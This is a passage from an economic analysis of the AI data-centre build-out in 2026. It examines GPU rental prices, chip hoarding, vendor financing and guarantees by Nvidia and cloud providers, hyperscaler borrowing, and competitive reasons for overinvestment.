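Higher costs can also push up rents. SemiAnalysis reports that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for some kinds of memory were heading for four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects. Higher costs would explain rents rising while fewer chips were in use, but they can't by themselves explain why rents and the number of chips in use both rose.

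Comparing rents over several years is harder because chips improve. Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour and a new chip does three times as much work for $6. Customers can now get an H100-hour of work for $2, so the H100's owner has to cut its rent to about $2, even if every chip in the world is in use. Because better chips pull down the rents of older ones, a fall in an old chip's rent is weak evidence of a glut, and a rise is fairly strong evidence of demand.

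### Rental prices from 2023 to November 2026

The H100 was scarce when it came into general use in 2023, and its purchase price rose that year from about $25,000 to more than $40,000, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026). IntuitionLabs reports that Amazon often charged more than $60 an hour for eight H100s in mid-2023, or over $7.50 each. By the end of 2025, rents had fallen 64%, according to Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*. The fall is consistent with the growing supply of H100s, and newer chips were also coming onto the market.

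The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to a SemiAnalysis index based on a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, became available. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. By November, Kress was reporting renewals for the H100's generation at up to twice the original price.

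Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives price changes since January 2026. The figures come from the data company Ornn, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published them in October. Sarı (2026) collected advertised prices up to early November in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The most recent figures are in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

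| Nvidia chip | Change, January to October (Asianet Newsable) | Advertised price per hour, early November (Sarı) | "Implied" price per hour, 28 November (EconoTimes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | Up, amount not given | $1.94 | – |
| H100 (2022) | +35% | $3.92 | $2.95 |
| H200 (2024) | +160% | $4.61 | $6.88 |
| B200 (2024) | +120% | $7.99 | $9.52 |
| B300 (2025) | – | $9.32 | $10.85 |

The price levels differ widely, and EconoTimes doesn't define its "implied" price. Even for the same chip in the same week, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found an advertised price of $3.53, almost 30% above what customers were paying neoclouds.

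The size of the rise is uncertain too. Digital Citizen puts the B200's rental price at just under $5 in January and $5.50 to $5.80 by August, a rise of perhaps 15%. But Tunguz, an investor who uses Ornn's data, shows it rising from only $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. Andreessen Horowitz, which drew attention to Ornn's large increases, has also invested in Ornn, according to a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*. Every index shows rents rising in 2026, so the direction seems much more certain than the percentages.

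Sarı finds that the typical advertised price for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the price for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The price for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but that comparison is misleading because the group now includes the B300, which did not exist in 2024.

Some rental prices fell in November. The US government restricted chip exports to Southeast Asia and announced limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, which left some Asian data centres with capacity they had planned to rent to those companies. They looked for American customers instead, which increased the supply available to the United States. The B300's rental price dropped 7% in a few weeks, from $7.72 to $7.19, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace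 China demand*. That was still above the $4.55 charged for the same chip a year earlier.

SpaceX, which rents out AI chips alongside its rocket business, also cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Analysts at New Street Research, cited in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*, think SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices into line with those of large ones. According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁*, Elon Musk says that rents are falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for the large clusters that laboratories use for training, though he has an interest in saying so. If he is right, computing is scarcest for a few large laboratories, and we could infer little from their shortage about demand from ordinary businesses.

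Advertised prices can also take weeks or months to reflect a glut. Cloud companies usually fix the price of short-term rentals and change it only when their machines have been too empty or too full for a while, so SemiAnalysis considers utilisation the better early indicator for these rentals.

### Shortages of computing and chips without power

The companies still report shortages. In their second-quarter calls, covered by Hindustan Times, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy said that even $220 billion of capex wouldn't meet all the demand Amazon had for 2026. He expected the same in 2027 and called the demand already in hand for 2028 "striking". Alphabet's Anat Ashkenazi attributed her company's higher budget mainly to faster delivery of capacity "to meet growing demand". Both were defending large budgets to nervous investors, but the rise in rents supports their claims.

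However, The Business Times recalls that in November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that chips might pile up in storage because he had nowhere to plug them in. It also reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about $200 billion of data-centre projects in the first half of 2026. Alderson estimates that a data centre takes two to three years to build, while chips arrive six to twelve months after the order. A company that orders chips for a building's planned opening will have to store them if the building is late.

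A company can therefore be short of usable computing and have too many chips at the same time. It can't rent out the stored chips, so rents stay high. If the hypothetical data centre got power for its other 20,000 chips, it could rent out 25% more capacity without buying anything new. If many sites were in that position, rents could fall quickly once the power arrived. Nobody outside the companies knows how many chips lack power.

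### Double ordering and hoarding

Shortages also encourage customers to order more than they need. Suppose customers need 1,000 network routers, but the manufacturer can make only 800 and gives each customer 80% of its order. A customer who needs 100 will order 125 to get them all. If everyone does this, orders rise to 1,250 and the manufacturer can fill only 64% of them, so next time the same customer orders 156. Orders are now more than 50% larger than the customers' needs, which haven't changed. Customers can also place the same order with two suppliers and cancel whichever is slower. In 1997, Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang called this behaviour shortage gaming.

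Cisco, the largest maker of the equipment that directs internet traffic, ran into this problem at the end of the telecom boom. In 2000 parts were scarce, and some customers had to wait months for delivery. Many placed duplicate orders with Cisco's competitors or distributors. Cisco saw its backlog grow and committed to buying large quantities of parts in advance. The manufacturers competing to build its equipment also reserved parts for the same jobs, so parts suppliers counted the same demand several times.

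Cisco's inventory roughly doubled, from $1.2 billion in July 2000 to $2.5 billion in January 2001. Its revenue for the quarter ending that January was $6.75 billion, about 55% higher than a year earlier. In the next quarter revenue fell 30%, to $4.73 billion, and Cisco wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory. Double ordering was one cause, and another was that many of its customers were telecom carriers and internet start-ups that were running out of money. But a few months before the write-off, Cisco's orders had seemed to show that it was building too little.

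AI companies have similar reasons to order too much. In June 2026 Tuhin Srivastava, whose company Baseten runs AI models for businesses, said that an order of 1,000 GPUs took 12 to 15 months to arrive. His cloud suppliers had also told him that B200 rents would rise about 94% when he renewed his contracts, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026). It would be sensible for such a buyer to reserve capacity early, perhaps from more than one supplier. But deposits make this expensive. SemiAnalysis reports that some laboratories and AI start-ups now pay more than 20% in advance on contracts of four years or longer. No public figures show how many AI orders are duplicates.

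Long contracts can be less firm than they look. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion by the 2029 financial year, according to CafeF. Anthropic is due to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. But IT之家 report that the agreement allows cancellation on 90 days' notice after early 2027, so SpaceX could then count on only about $9 billion at any time. SemiAnalysis expect Anthropic to give up a cluster of about 50,000 H200s that it rents from SpaceX, while Musk says that Anthropic will probably want much more capacity. If Anthropic does give up the cluster, it might be because it prefers newer chips, so its total demand wouldn't necessarily be falling.

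Customers can also hoard chips they already rent. SemiAnalysis found that customers with short-term capacity were refusing to give it up despite higher prices, and some were subletting part of their clusters. Laboratories were renewing old contracts, which kept those chips off the market. Neoclouds were pushing prices up further by buying hardware before it became more expensive. *AI Token Futures Market* also attributes "speculative hoarding" to the 2023 shortage, but cites only a 2014 paper for this.

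In the invented data centre, customers pay for 15,200 chips that aren't running a job at an average moment. Some of these are a reasonable reserve for busy periods. If customers stopped worrying about shortages and gave up half of these idle chips, the number of powered chips without a renter would rise from 4,000 to 11,600, even though customers were doing as much work as before. Hoarding also raises both rents and the number of rented chips, so the price-and-quantity test can't distinguish it from demand from people who are using the chips.

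### Would the machines stay full if prices covered all costs?

A full data centre shows that customers are using its machines, or at least paying to keep them, at current prices, but those prices may be too low to cover the cost of building it. Suppose, as before, that equipment makes up 60% of capex and each dollar of capex requires 40 cents of revenue a year. If the equipment for one H100 costs $30,000, total capex is $50,000 and the chip has to bring in $20,000 a year, or about $2.40 an hour if customers rent it 95% of the time. The one-year contract price in October 2025 was $1.70, almost 30% less, so an owner renting at that price could have had a full data centre and still lost money. Introl estimates that an owner who wants to do better than the stock market needs $2.85 an hour.

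On either estimate, the latest H100 price of $2.95 is just high enough. But the renters also have to earn enough to keep paying it. OpenAI's reported operating costs in the third quarter were about twice its revenue, so it would have to double its revenue, cut its costs or keep finding investors. Anthropic's revenue is many times the cost of serving its customers, which suggests that much of its usage would continue at higher prices.

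Laboratories also let people use their models for free. Those requests occupy chips, and when the chips are full, the laboratory may have to turn some users away. This can make demand look stronger than it is, because many of those users might leave if they had to pay. Low prices for paying customers have a similar effect. Kress says that token prices fell almost 60% between May and November, which encouraged people to use more AI. After a 60% fall, customers have to buy 2.5 times as many tokens to keep revenue level. The lower prices can still be profitable if better chips and software have made each token much cheaper to produce.

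Utilisation also doesn't show who is using the chips or for what. A laboratory pays the same rent whether it fills a cluster with customers' requests or with its own research, and whether the money comes from sales or from investors and suppliers.

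## How much of the demand is paid for by the sellers and lenders themselves?

Nvidia's investments in AI laboratories could pay for at most about a fifth of its data-centre sales in 2026, though they matter much more to the few laboratories that receive them. Nvidia has also promised to cover some losses if its customers stop paying for their buildings. Lenders have become a larger source of money than suppliers. Hyperscalers issued $194 billion of bonds in the first half of 2026, equal to more than half of their capital spending in those months.

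### One loop in numbers

Suppose a young cloud company buys $100 of chips. The chip maker buys $30 of the company's shares, lenders provide $50, and the remaining $20 comes from the company's users. The chip maker reports $100 of sales, although users have paid for only $20 of them so far.

If the chip maker stops investing, the next order falls to $70. If the lenders stop too, it falls to $20, even though users are paying as much as before. But if users' payments grow to $100 in the meantime, the company no longer needs the outside money, and the loop ends without harm.

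The chip maker can profit even if its customer goes bankrupt. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so $100 of its chips cost roughly $25 to make. A supplier with that margin who invests $30 in a customer to win a $100 order is $45 ahead before other expenses, even if the shares become worthless. Lenders who put up $50 could lose most of it.

This assumes the customer would have bought nothing without the investment. If it would have bought $70 of chips anyway, the $30 investment adds only $22.50 of gross profit, and a bankruptcy leaves the supplier $7.50 worse off than if it had never invested. At this 75% margin, a $30 investment has to bring in at least $40 of extra sales to break even if the shares become worthless. A supplier's investment is weaker evidence of confidence in a customer than a bank's loan, because the supplier also profits from the extra sales, while the bank earns only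 interest.

### What Nvidia has paid and promised

Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, according to The Business Times. OpenAI can spend this money on anything, including covering its losses. The $30 billion would cover about eight months of losses at the adjusted operating loss reported for the third quarter. Nvidia had announced plans in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion, so the amount a company eventually pays can differ greatly from the amount first announced.

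A larger commitment concerns a data-centre campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will rent nine buildings for twenty years from SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. According to *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026), SB Energy can look for another tenant or a buyer if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying. Nvidia then covers any gap between a guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy recovers. If the guaranteed value of a building's lease were $10 billion and SB Energy recovered $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion.

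Dina's *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (2026) stresses that Nvidia is backing the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent, but Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026) reports that the guarantee also covers part of the lease and power payments. Either way, Nvidia could owe at most $105 billion across the whole site. Each guarantee starts only when its building is ready, and Nvidia expects the first to start in its 2029 financial year, which begins in January 2028. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by mid-November 2026, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026).

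OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any payments, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. An OpenAI bankruptcy would also probably come when AI companies in general were doing badly, so Nvidia would most likely have to pay while new tenants were scarce and its own sales were falling.

No cash has changed hands under the guarantee yet, but it can create demand for chips. The campus will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively, and in its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* Nvidia expects each generation of equipment there to bring in $150–200 billion. The guarantee also makes borrowing costs harder to interpret, because banks that lend at low rates to build the campus may be relying on Nvidia's credit rather than OpenAI's. But Perera (2026), in *Who Pays First*, found a clause that lets SB Energy sell a building and keep the right to Nvidia's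 payments, which would leave the new owner and its bank without that protection.

Nvidia supports smaller cloud companies too. It owns part of CoreWeave, which buys its chips, and has promised to rent capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. CoreWeave disclosed the promise in September 2025, with an initial value of $6.3 billion and an end date in 2032. In newer agreements with other cloud companies, Nvidia sells the equipment upfront and later receives a share of the rental income above a guaranteed minimum. Nvidia lists up to $32 billion for these agreements among its own commitments, so it appears to guarantee the minimum itself. Nvidia can reduce or cancel some of them if the cloud company doesn't find financing or never switches the equipment on, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia*.

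Nvidia also rents computing from cloud companies, and by July had agreed to pay them $29 billion over several years. It says it uses this capacity to design chips and develop its own AI models, but the rent also helps those companies afford more Nvidia chips.

### How much of Nvidia's sales this could explain

Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia had announced investments of nearly $50 billion in frontier laboratories by August. Its data-centre sales from February to October 2026 were about $272 billion. If the laboratories had received all $50 billion and spent all of it on Nvidia chips in those nine months, the investments would have paid for 18% of the sales. The true share is probably much lower, because laboratories also pay salaries and rent other companies' chips.

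Nvidia's money could be much more important for the laboratories. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026) cites Colette Kress's estimate that frontier laboratories will account for about 15% of data-centre revenue in 2026. That would be about $41 billion over the nine months, less than Nvidia's announced investments in the laboratories. It is unclear whether she counts chips that laboratories rent through cloud companies.

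Tunguz (2026) puts Nvidia's stakes in AI start-ups and cloud companies higher, at $101 billion. But in the first half of its financial year Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion in gains on shares it owned, so its stakes are worth much more than it paid.

Tunguz also treats Nvidia's more generous payment terms as vendor financing. Customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July, up from 45 the quarter before. They owed Nvidia $63 billion at the end of July, including about $16 billion of extra credit that they would not have had at the old pace. Tunguz thinks this helped smaller buyers, whose purchases were growing faster than the hyperscalers'. Nvidia attributes the change to large agreements with "certain investment-grade customers", meaning companies with good credit ratings. If so, most of the extra credit probably went to companies that could have paid sooner.

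By October customers owed Nvidia $81 billion, or about 64 days of sales. Payment terms are therefore still longer than normal, but they haven't lengthened much further.

### Cloud companies that own part of their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to Anthropic, and Amazon and Google are also among its largest investors. Hindustan Times, describing the prospectus, reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and may add up to $15 billion. Mint's *Explained* gives $13 billion invested and an option on another $20 billion. Both total $33 billion, so they may differ only in how they count one $5 billion payment. Amazon releases some of its financing in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones in computing capacity, so Anthropic gets more of Amazon's money as it uses more computing.

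In return, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. Amazon's $33 billion would cover 30% of this minimum, the same share the chip maker provides in the invented loop. If Anthropic's customers pay for the other 70%, end users will have funded most of the contract.

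Google's arrangement is similar. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* describes an agreement for up to $20 billion of notes that convert into Anthropic shares, with an option for Alphabet to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price instead. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Google can also make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Funding with that condition is better evidence of demand than Amazon's funding tied to capacity milestones, because Anthropic has to sell something to get it.

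The chip designer Broadcom provides the most direct example of vendor financing. Rijo reports that $42 billion of notes cover Anthropic's chip rent at 9% interest. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so a dollar of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.54. Meanwhile, the chips are in use, and Anthropic's cash flow looks better than if it paid rent normally.

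Oracle borrows to build data centres for OpenAI, though it is not a large investor in the company. The Business Times puts the companies' contract at around $300 billion. Spread over five years, that would be $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's run rate in September.

These arrangements are at very different stages:

| Arrangement | Amount | Status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | $30 billion | Paid | The Business Times |
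| Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus | Up to $105 billion | Signed; Nvidia pays only if OpenAI fails to | Avcioglu |
| Nvidia's purchase of SB Energy shares | $1.5 billion | Paid in advance | Perera |
| Nvidia's agreements with smaller cloud companies | Up to $32 billion | Signed; depends on financing and working equipment | Libnanews |
| Oracle's contract to supply OpenAI | About $300 billion | Signed; mostly still to be delivered | The Business Times |
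| Amazon's investment in Anthropic | About $18 billion | Paid | Hindustan Times |
| Further funding from Amazon | Up to $15 billion | Conditional | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic's minimum spending at Amazon | $110 billion | Signed; due even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity | Mint |

Adding up this column would be a mistake because it mixes money already paid with promises that may never cost anything, and some of the amounts cover a decade or more.

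### What a contract backlog contains

A backlog is the value of signed contracts for services that a company hasn't delivered yet. When a customer signs a ten-year contract for $100 billion, the cloud company adds the whole $100 billion to its backlog at once, but it books revenue only as it provides the computing. Kress puts the cloud industry's backlog at $2.5 trillion, up from about $2 trillion three months earlier.

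A large part of the $2.5 trillion depends on OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up the minimum amounts that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. These amounts and Oracle's contract with OpenAI make up 23% of the total. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. Including OpenAI's part of that backlog brings the two laboratories' share to roughly a third, although the figures come from different dates.

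OpenAI is losing money, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 despite a profitable second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's payments for computing stay fixed even if its customers leave. Even if a customer can't cancel a contract, payment still depends on the customer's ability to pay. If a laboratory went bankrupt, the cloud company would have a legal claim against it and would need to find a new tenant for the data centre.

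Anthropic's minimum payments look manageable for now. It owes Google and Amazon a minimum of about $28 billion a year on average, and its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter alone. But the minimums are only part of what it has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's chip contracts total roughly $800 billion.

### The turn to debt

Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capex. A profitable company can have negative free cash flow because its accounts spread the cost of a data centre over many years, while it pays the builders during construction. If a company earns $100 billion in cash and spends $130 billion on capex, it must cover the remaining $30 billion by borrowing, selling shares or using savings. Amazon and Alphabet both had negative free cash flow in their latest results, and hyperscalers have been selling many more bonds.

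The table compares bond sales reported by The Business Times with capex. The capex figures for 2024 and 2025 cover five companies, and the figure for early 2026 leaves out Oracle.

| Period | Bonds issued | Capex | Bonds as a share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $17 billion | $226 billion | 8% |
| 2025 | $109 billion | $381 billion | 29% |
| January–June 2026 | $194 billion | About $305 billion | 64% |

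Adding Oracle's capex would lower the last figure somewhat. Companies may also have used some of the money to repay old bonds or saved it for later construction. But these factors are much too small to explain the change since 2024.

Bonds a company issues appear on its balance sheet, where investors can see them. Meta instead financed its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a separate company, owned mostly by funds run by the private lender Blue Owl Capital. That company raised $27 billion and owns the campus. Meta rents the site, so its balance sheet doesn't show the $27 billion as its own debt. Meta can leave after four years, but it has promised a capped payment if it leaves early and the campus has lost too much value. Nvidia made a similar promise in Ohio, but Meta's guarantee covers a building for its own use.

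Ordinary leases can also stay off the balance sheet until they begin. In February, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that five hyperscalers had signed $662 billion of data-centre leases that hadn't started. Microsoft's total for such leases grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Counting only bonds and loans therefore underestimates how much these companies have promised to pay.

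Investors can insure against default with credit default swaps. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the company fails to pay its debts. If lenders would recover a fraction R of their money in a default, then roughly

yearly chance of default = spread / (1 − R).

A spread of 2% and a recovery rate of 40% imply a default probability of about 3.3% a year. This estimate is somewhat too high, because sellers of default protection also want to be paid for taking the risk.

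Trading in credit default swaps on seven AI-linked companies rose from an average of $2 billion a week in July to more than $9 billion a week in September. According to The Business Times, traders watch Oracle's spread most closely. More lending could explain the jump in trading even if people don't expect defaults, because a bank that has lent a lot to data-centre builders may buy swaps to avoid having too much at risk in one industry.

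Borrowing has become more expensive for companies investing in AI computing. NDTV Profit reports that spreads on Amazon's, Alphabet's and Meta's bonds had widened since October, and that credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, had become more expensive for Oracle and CoreWeave. The yield on a $3.1 billion CoreWeave financing rose from 7.62% to 8.36%, which would cost the company only about $23 million more a year. Lenders were demanding more money but were still willing to lend.

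### Minsky's stages

The economist Hyman Minsky sorted borrowers by how they can pay their debts. If a company borrows $100 at 8% interest and has to repay $20 of the loan each year, its payments in the first year total $28.

| Stage | Cash earned in the first year | How the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge finance | $30 | It pays the interest and the $20 from its earnings |
| Speculative finance | $15 | It pays the interest, but has to borrow again to repay the $20 |
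| Ponzi finance | $5 | It has to borrow or sell something even to pay the interest |

The stages describe how much a company depends on new lenders. A hedge borrower can survive a few years without new loans, while a Ponzi borrower needs new money almost immediately. "Ponzi" doesn't imply fraud here, and many sound young companies would fall into that stage. Minsky thought that long periods of success push an economy towards the later stages, because lenders who have had few losses accept weaker borrowers.

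Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are probably still hedge borrowers. They could pay their debts out of earnings if they built less, although they can't easily escape leases they have already signed. Oracle and CoreWeave look closer to speculative borrowers. Wachter and Wachter describe a $50 billion financing programme that Oracle started in February 2026 to fund a single year's construction. Oracle would struggle if lenders refused to renew its debt.

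OpenAI's operating costs are about twice its revenue, which puts it at what Minsky called the Ponzi stage. But it has raised much of its money by selling shares, on which it owes no interest. Its main fixed obligations are computing contracts, and those obligations grow as new data centres open.

Anthropic shows why the test should cover a whole company and not a single loan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi counts $131 billion on hand, so Anthropic could pay the interest on its Broadcom notes in cash. Considered on their own, the notes look like Ponzi finance because the interest is added to the debt.

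The industry as a whole is more fragile than its strongest companies, because they get revenue from the weaker companies' rent and chip orders. The Business Times argues that some companies could have trouble even if spending only holds steady, because they borrowed on forecasts that it would keep accelerating, and their interest and lease payments are fixed.

### Why funding a customer can make sense

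Nvidia argues that its customers have more business than they can finance, describing them in its July-quarter commentary as "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". This is plausible, because Nvidia knows how many chips a customer has ordered and how quickly it has put earlier ones to use. With that knowledge, it can safely fund a three-year-old company that a bank would refuse for lack of collateral. However, equipment makers gave similar reasons for lending to telecom carriers, and a supplier with a 75% margin can absorb losses on many of its customers.

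Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) reports that Kress promised a stricter review of future investments and guarantees on the November earnings call, with priority for sites, power connections and buildings. Those assets keep their value longer than chips do. But the promise would be more convincing if Nvidia turned some customers down. Its maximum exposure under its guarantees had just risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion. Kress was also only interim chief executive, and the board brought back her predecessor, Jensen Huang, five days after the call.

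Some circular deals would exist even in a healthy market. Danni Hewson of the investment platform AJ Bell told Cyprus Mail that there are not many companies in this business. When a few firms make the chips, own the data centres and have the most cash to invest, they will often invest in each other.

Hyperscalers have also paid for most of the build-out themselves. From 2024 to June 2026, their bond sales equaled about 35% of their capex, and most of the rest must have come from operating cash. The evidence for this is much weaker in the first half of 2026 than over the whole period.

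Anthropic hasn't yet needed most of its investors' money either. By thezvi's count, it has raised $141 billion, only $10 billion more than it has on hand, and it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Customers have therefore paid for most of the computing it has used so far, and it would be wrong to count Amazon's and Google's investments as money Anthropic has already spent on their computers.

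When suppliers and lenders fund chip purchases, sales become weaker evidence of demand, but the funding doesn't show that the demand is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that record chip sales have a 90% chance if end users' demand is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing such sales would raise an observer's confidence in strong demand from 50% to 75%. If suppliers and lenders would pay for many of the chips either way, the 30% might rise to 75%. The ratio would then fall to 1.2, and the same sales would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to only about 55%.

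Heavy outside financing is also weak evidence about whether a takeoff has begun. A laboratory whose AI systems had become good at research would want far more chips before it had any new products to sell. It would have to borrow, sell shares or ask for credit from its suppliers, who would be eager to provide it. Its accounts might then look much like those of a laboratory that had borrowed too much because of a mistaken forecast.

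## Could rivalry alone keep companies spending?

Rivalry alone could keep companies building data centres even when they would all earn more by building less. Each company only has to expect to do worse if it holds back while its rivals build, even without automated research or inflated forecasts. Executives at Alphabet and Meta have said much the same since 2024. It is harder to tell how much of the actual spending is due to rivalry, because companies that serve the same growing market would raise their budgets together even without it.

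### A game in which building always pays

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to build a large data centre. The table shows one company's profit, in invented units, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Company builds | 14 | 4 |

If its rival holds back, a company earns 14 by building and 10 by holding back too. If its rival builds, the company earns 4 by building and 0 by holding back. Building earns more either way, so both companies build and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 10 if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies can end up in it even if they predict the result perfectly.

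Wang and Chen describe cloud companies' capital spending as partly defensive in this sense, and warn that it can destroy value even if it protects a company's position. Buntz (2026) adds in *The gunslinger's dilemma* that chief executives have a personal motive to spend. If they overspend, they can say that the whole industry did the same, an excuse they would not have if they held back and lost the market.

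Companies that face this choice every year could in principle learn restraint. Suppose each threatens to build every year once the other has built. A company that builds alone then gains 4 in the first year but loses 6 in every later year, so restraint is more profitable for any company that values next year's profit at more than 40% of this year's, as almost every company does. Rivalry therefore causes lasting overbuilding only if something prevents restraint. There may be too many competitors, or the first company to build may win the market permanently, leaving rivals no chance to punish it later. Competition law also generally stops companies from agreeing to build less.

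Changwon Chung of the investment bank Nomura calls the AI race "a game of chicken which nobody can quit" in The Straits Times' *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (2026). Nomura puts the chance that the race continues at 75%. Strictly speaking, chicken is a different game, because a driver who expects the other to keep going would rather swerve than crash. If a price war cut the profit when both companies build from 4 to −2, a company that was sure its rival would build should hold back and earn 0. So rivalry can sustain the spending only while building alongside the others is more profitable than staying out.

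### Deterrence, pre-emption and signalling

Deterrence means building to keep a competitor out. Michael Spence showed in 1977 that an established company might hold spare capacity so that it could raise output and cut prices if a newcomer arrived. A newcomer that expects this stays away. Avinash Dixit pointed out in 1980 that the threat works only if the company would want to use the capacity after the newcomer arrived. In his model, the established company never builds capacity that it would leave idle, so data centres that are fully used could still have been built to deter competitors.

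Pre-emption means taking something scarce before a rival does. In Steven Grenadier's 1996 model of property developers, this can cause overbuilding. Waiting lets a developer learn more about demand, but a competitor may build first. Fear of that can start a rush of construction even while demand is falling.

Suppose a company can build a data center campus for $10 billion, and the campus is equally likely to turn out to be worth $16 billion or $6 billion. Building now earns $1 billion on average. Waiting a year to find out, and building only if the campus will be worth $16 billion, earns $3 billion on average. But if there is more than a two-thirds chance that a rival will take the site's power connection during that year, the company should build now, even though it has a 50% chance of losing $4 billion.

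Permits can run out in the same way. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* estimates that Texas could approve another 4 to 8 gigawatts of gas plants for data centres before 19 January. The governor who takes office that day has promised to pause permits but says she can't stop projects that already have them. Developers therefore have good reason to apply now, even if they aren't sure they will need the power.

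Signalling means spending, or promising to spend, in order to impress someone. The audience can be investors, staff or governments:

- Investors may reward it if they fear falling behind their peers. Peter DeMarzo, Ron Kaniel and Ilan Kremer modelled this in 2007. If other people get rich from a new technology, they bid up the price of scarce things such as houses, so an investor who stayed out is worse off. Investors will then accept a poor average return on the technology, which makes it cheaper for companies to fund.
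- Researchers want to work where they will have plenty of chips. In a July 2025 post that Reece (2025) reproduces, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised "hundreds of billions of dollars" for computing right after describing the elite team he was hiring.
- Governments like domestic investment. Meta promised to invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, but Fortune (2025) reports that this also covers ordinary business operations and new hires.

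These motives leave different evidence:

| Motive | Who has to know about it | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Possible competitors | Capacity it would really use |
| Pre-emption | Nobody | Control of sites, power or chips |
| Signalling | Investors, staff or governments | Sometimes only an announcement |

### What executives say about building too little

On a July 2024 call, an analyst asked Alphabet whether the industry might have too much capacity within a year. Chief executive Sundar Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (Alphabet, 2024). He added that Alphabet could use any surplus elsewhere because the equipment has a long useful life, an argument that is more convincing for buildings than for chips. He also said that the leading models were converging on similar basic capabilities, which is roughly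 what one would expect if all the companies kept building without any of them gaining a lead.

Zuckerberg made a similar argument in September 2025. He accepted that AI might be in a bubble and said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, as Fortune (2025) reports. But he thought building too slowly was riskier, because superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might be possible within three years. If the chance of that were 10%, Meta would have a 90% chance of misspending $200 billion, so the risk would be justified only if missing superintelligence would cost the company at least $1.8 trillion.

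During 2026 executives began to talk more about their competitive position and how to pay for their spending. In July Pichai spent part of an earnings call denying that Google was falling behind, though he admitted that it needed to catch up in coding (The Next Web, *Google is not losing the AI race*, 2026). In August Zuckerberg published an essay defending the cost of Meta's infrastructure (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund*, 2026). But when Meta (2026) announced a large sale of shares in October, it put its AI plans under the heading "Investing with Financial Discipline".

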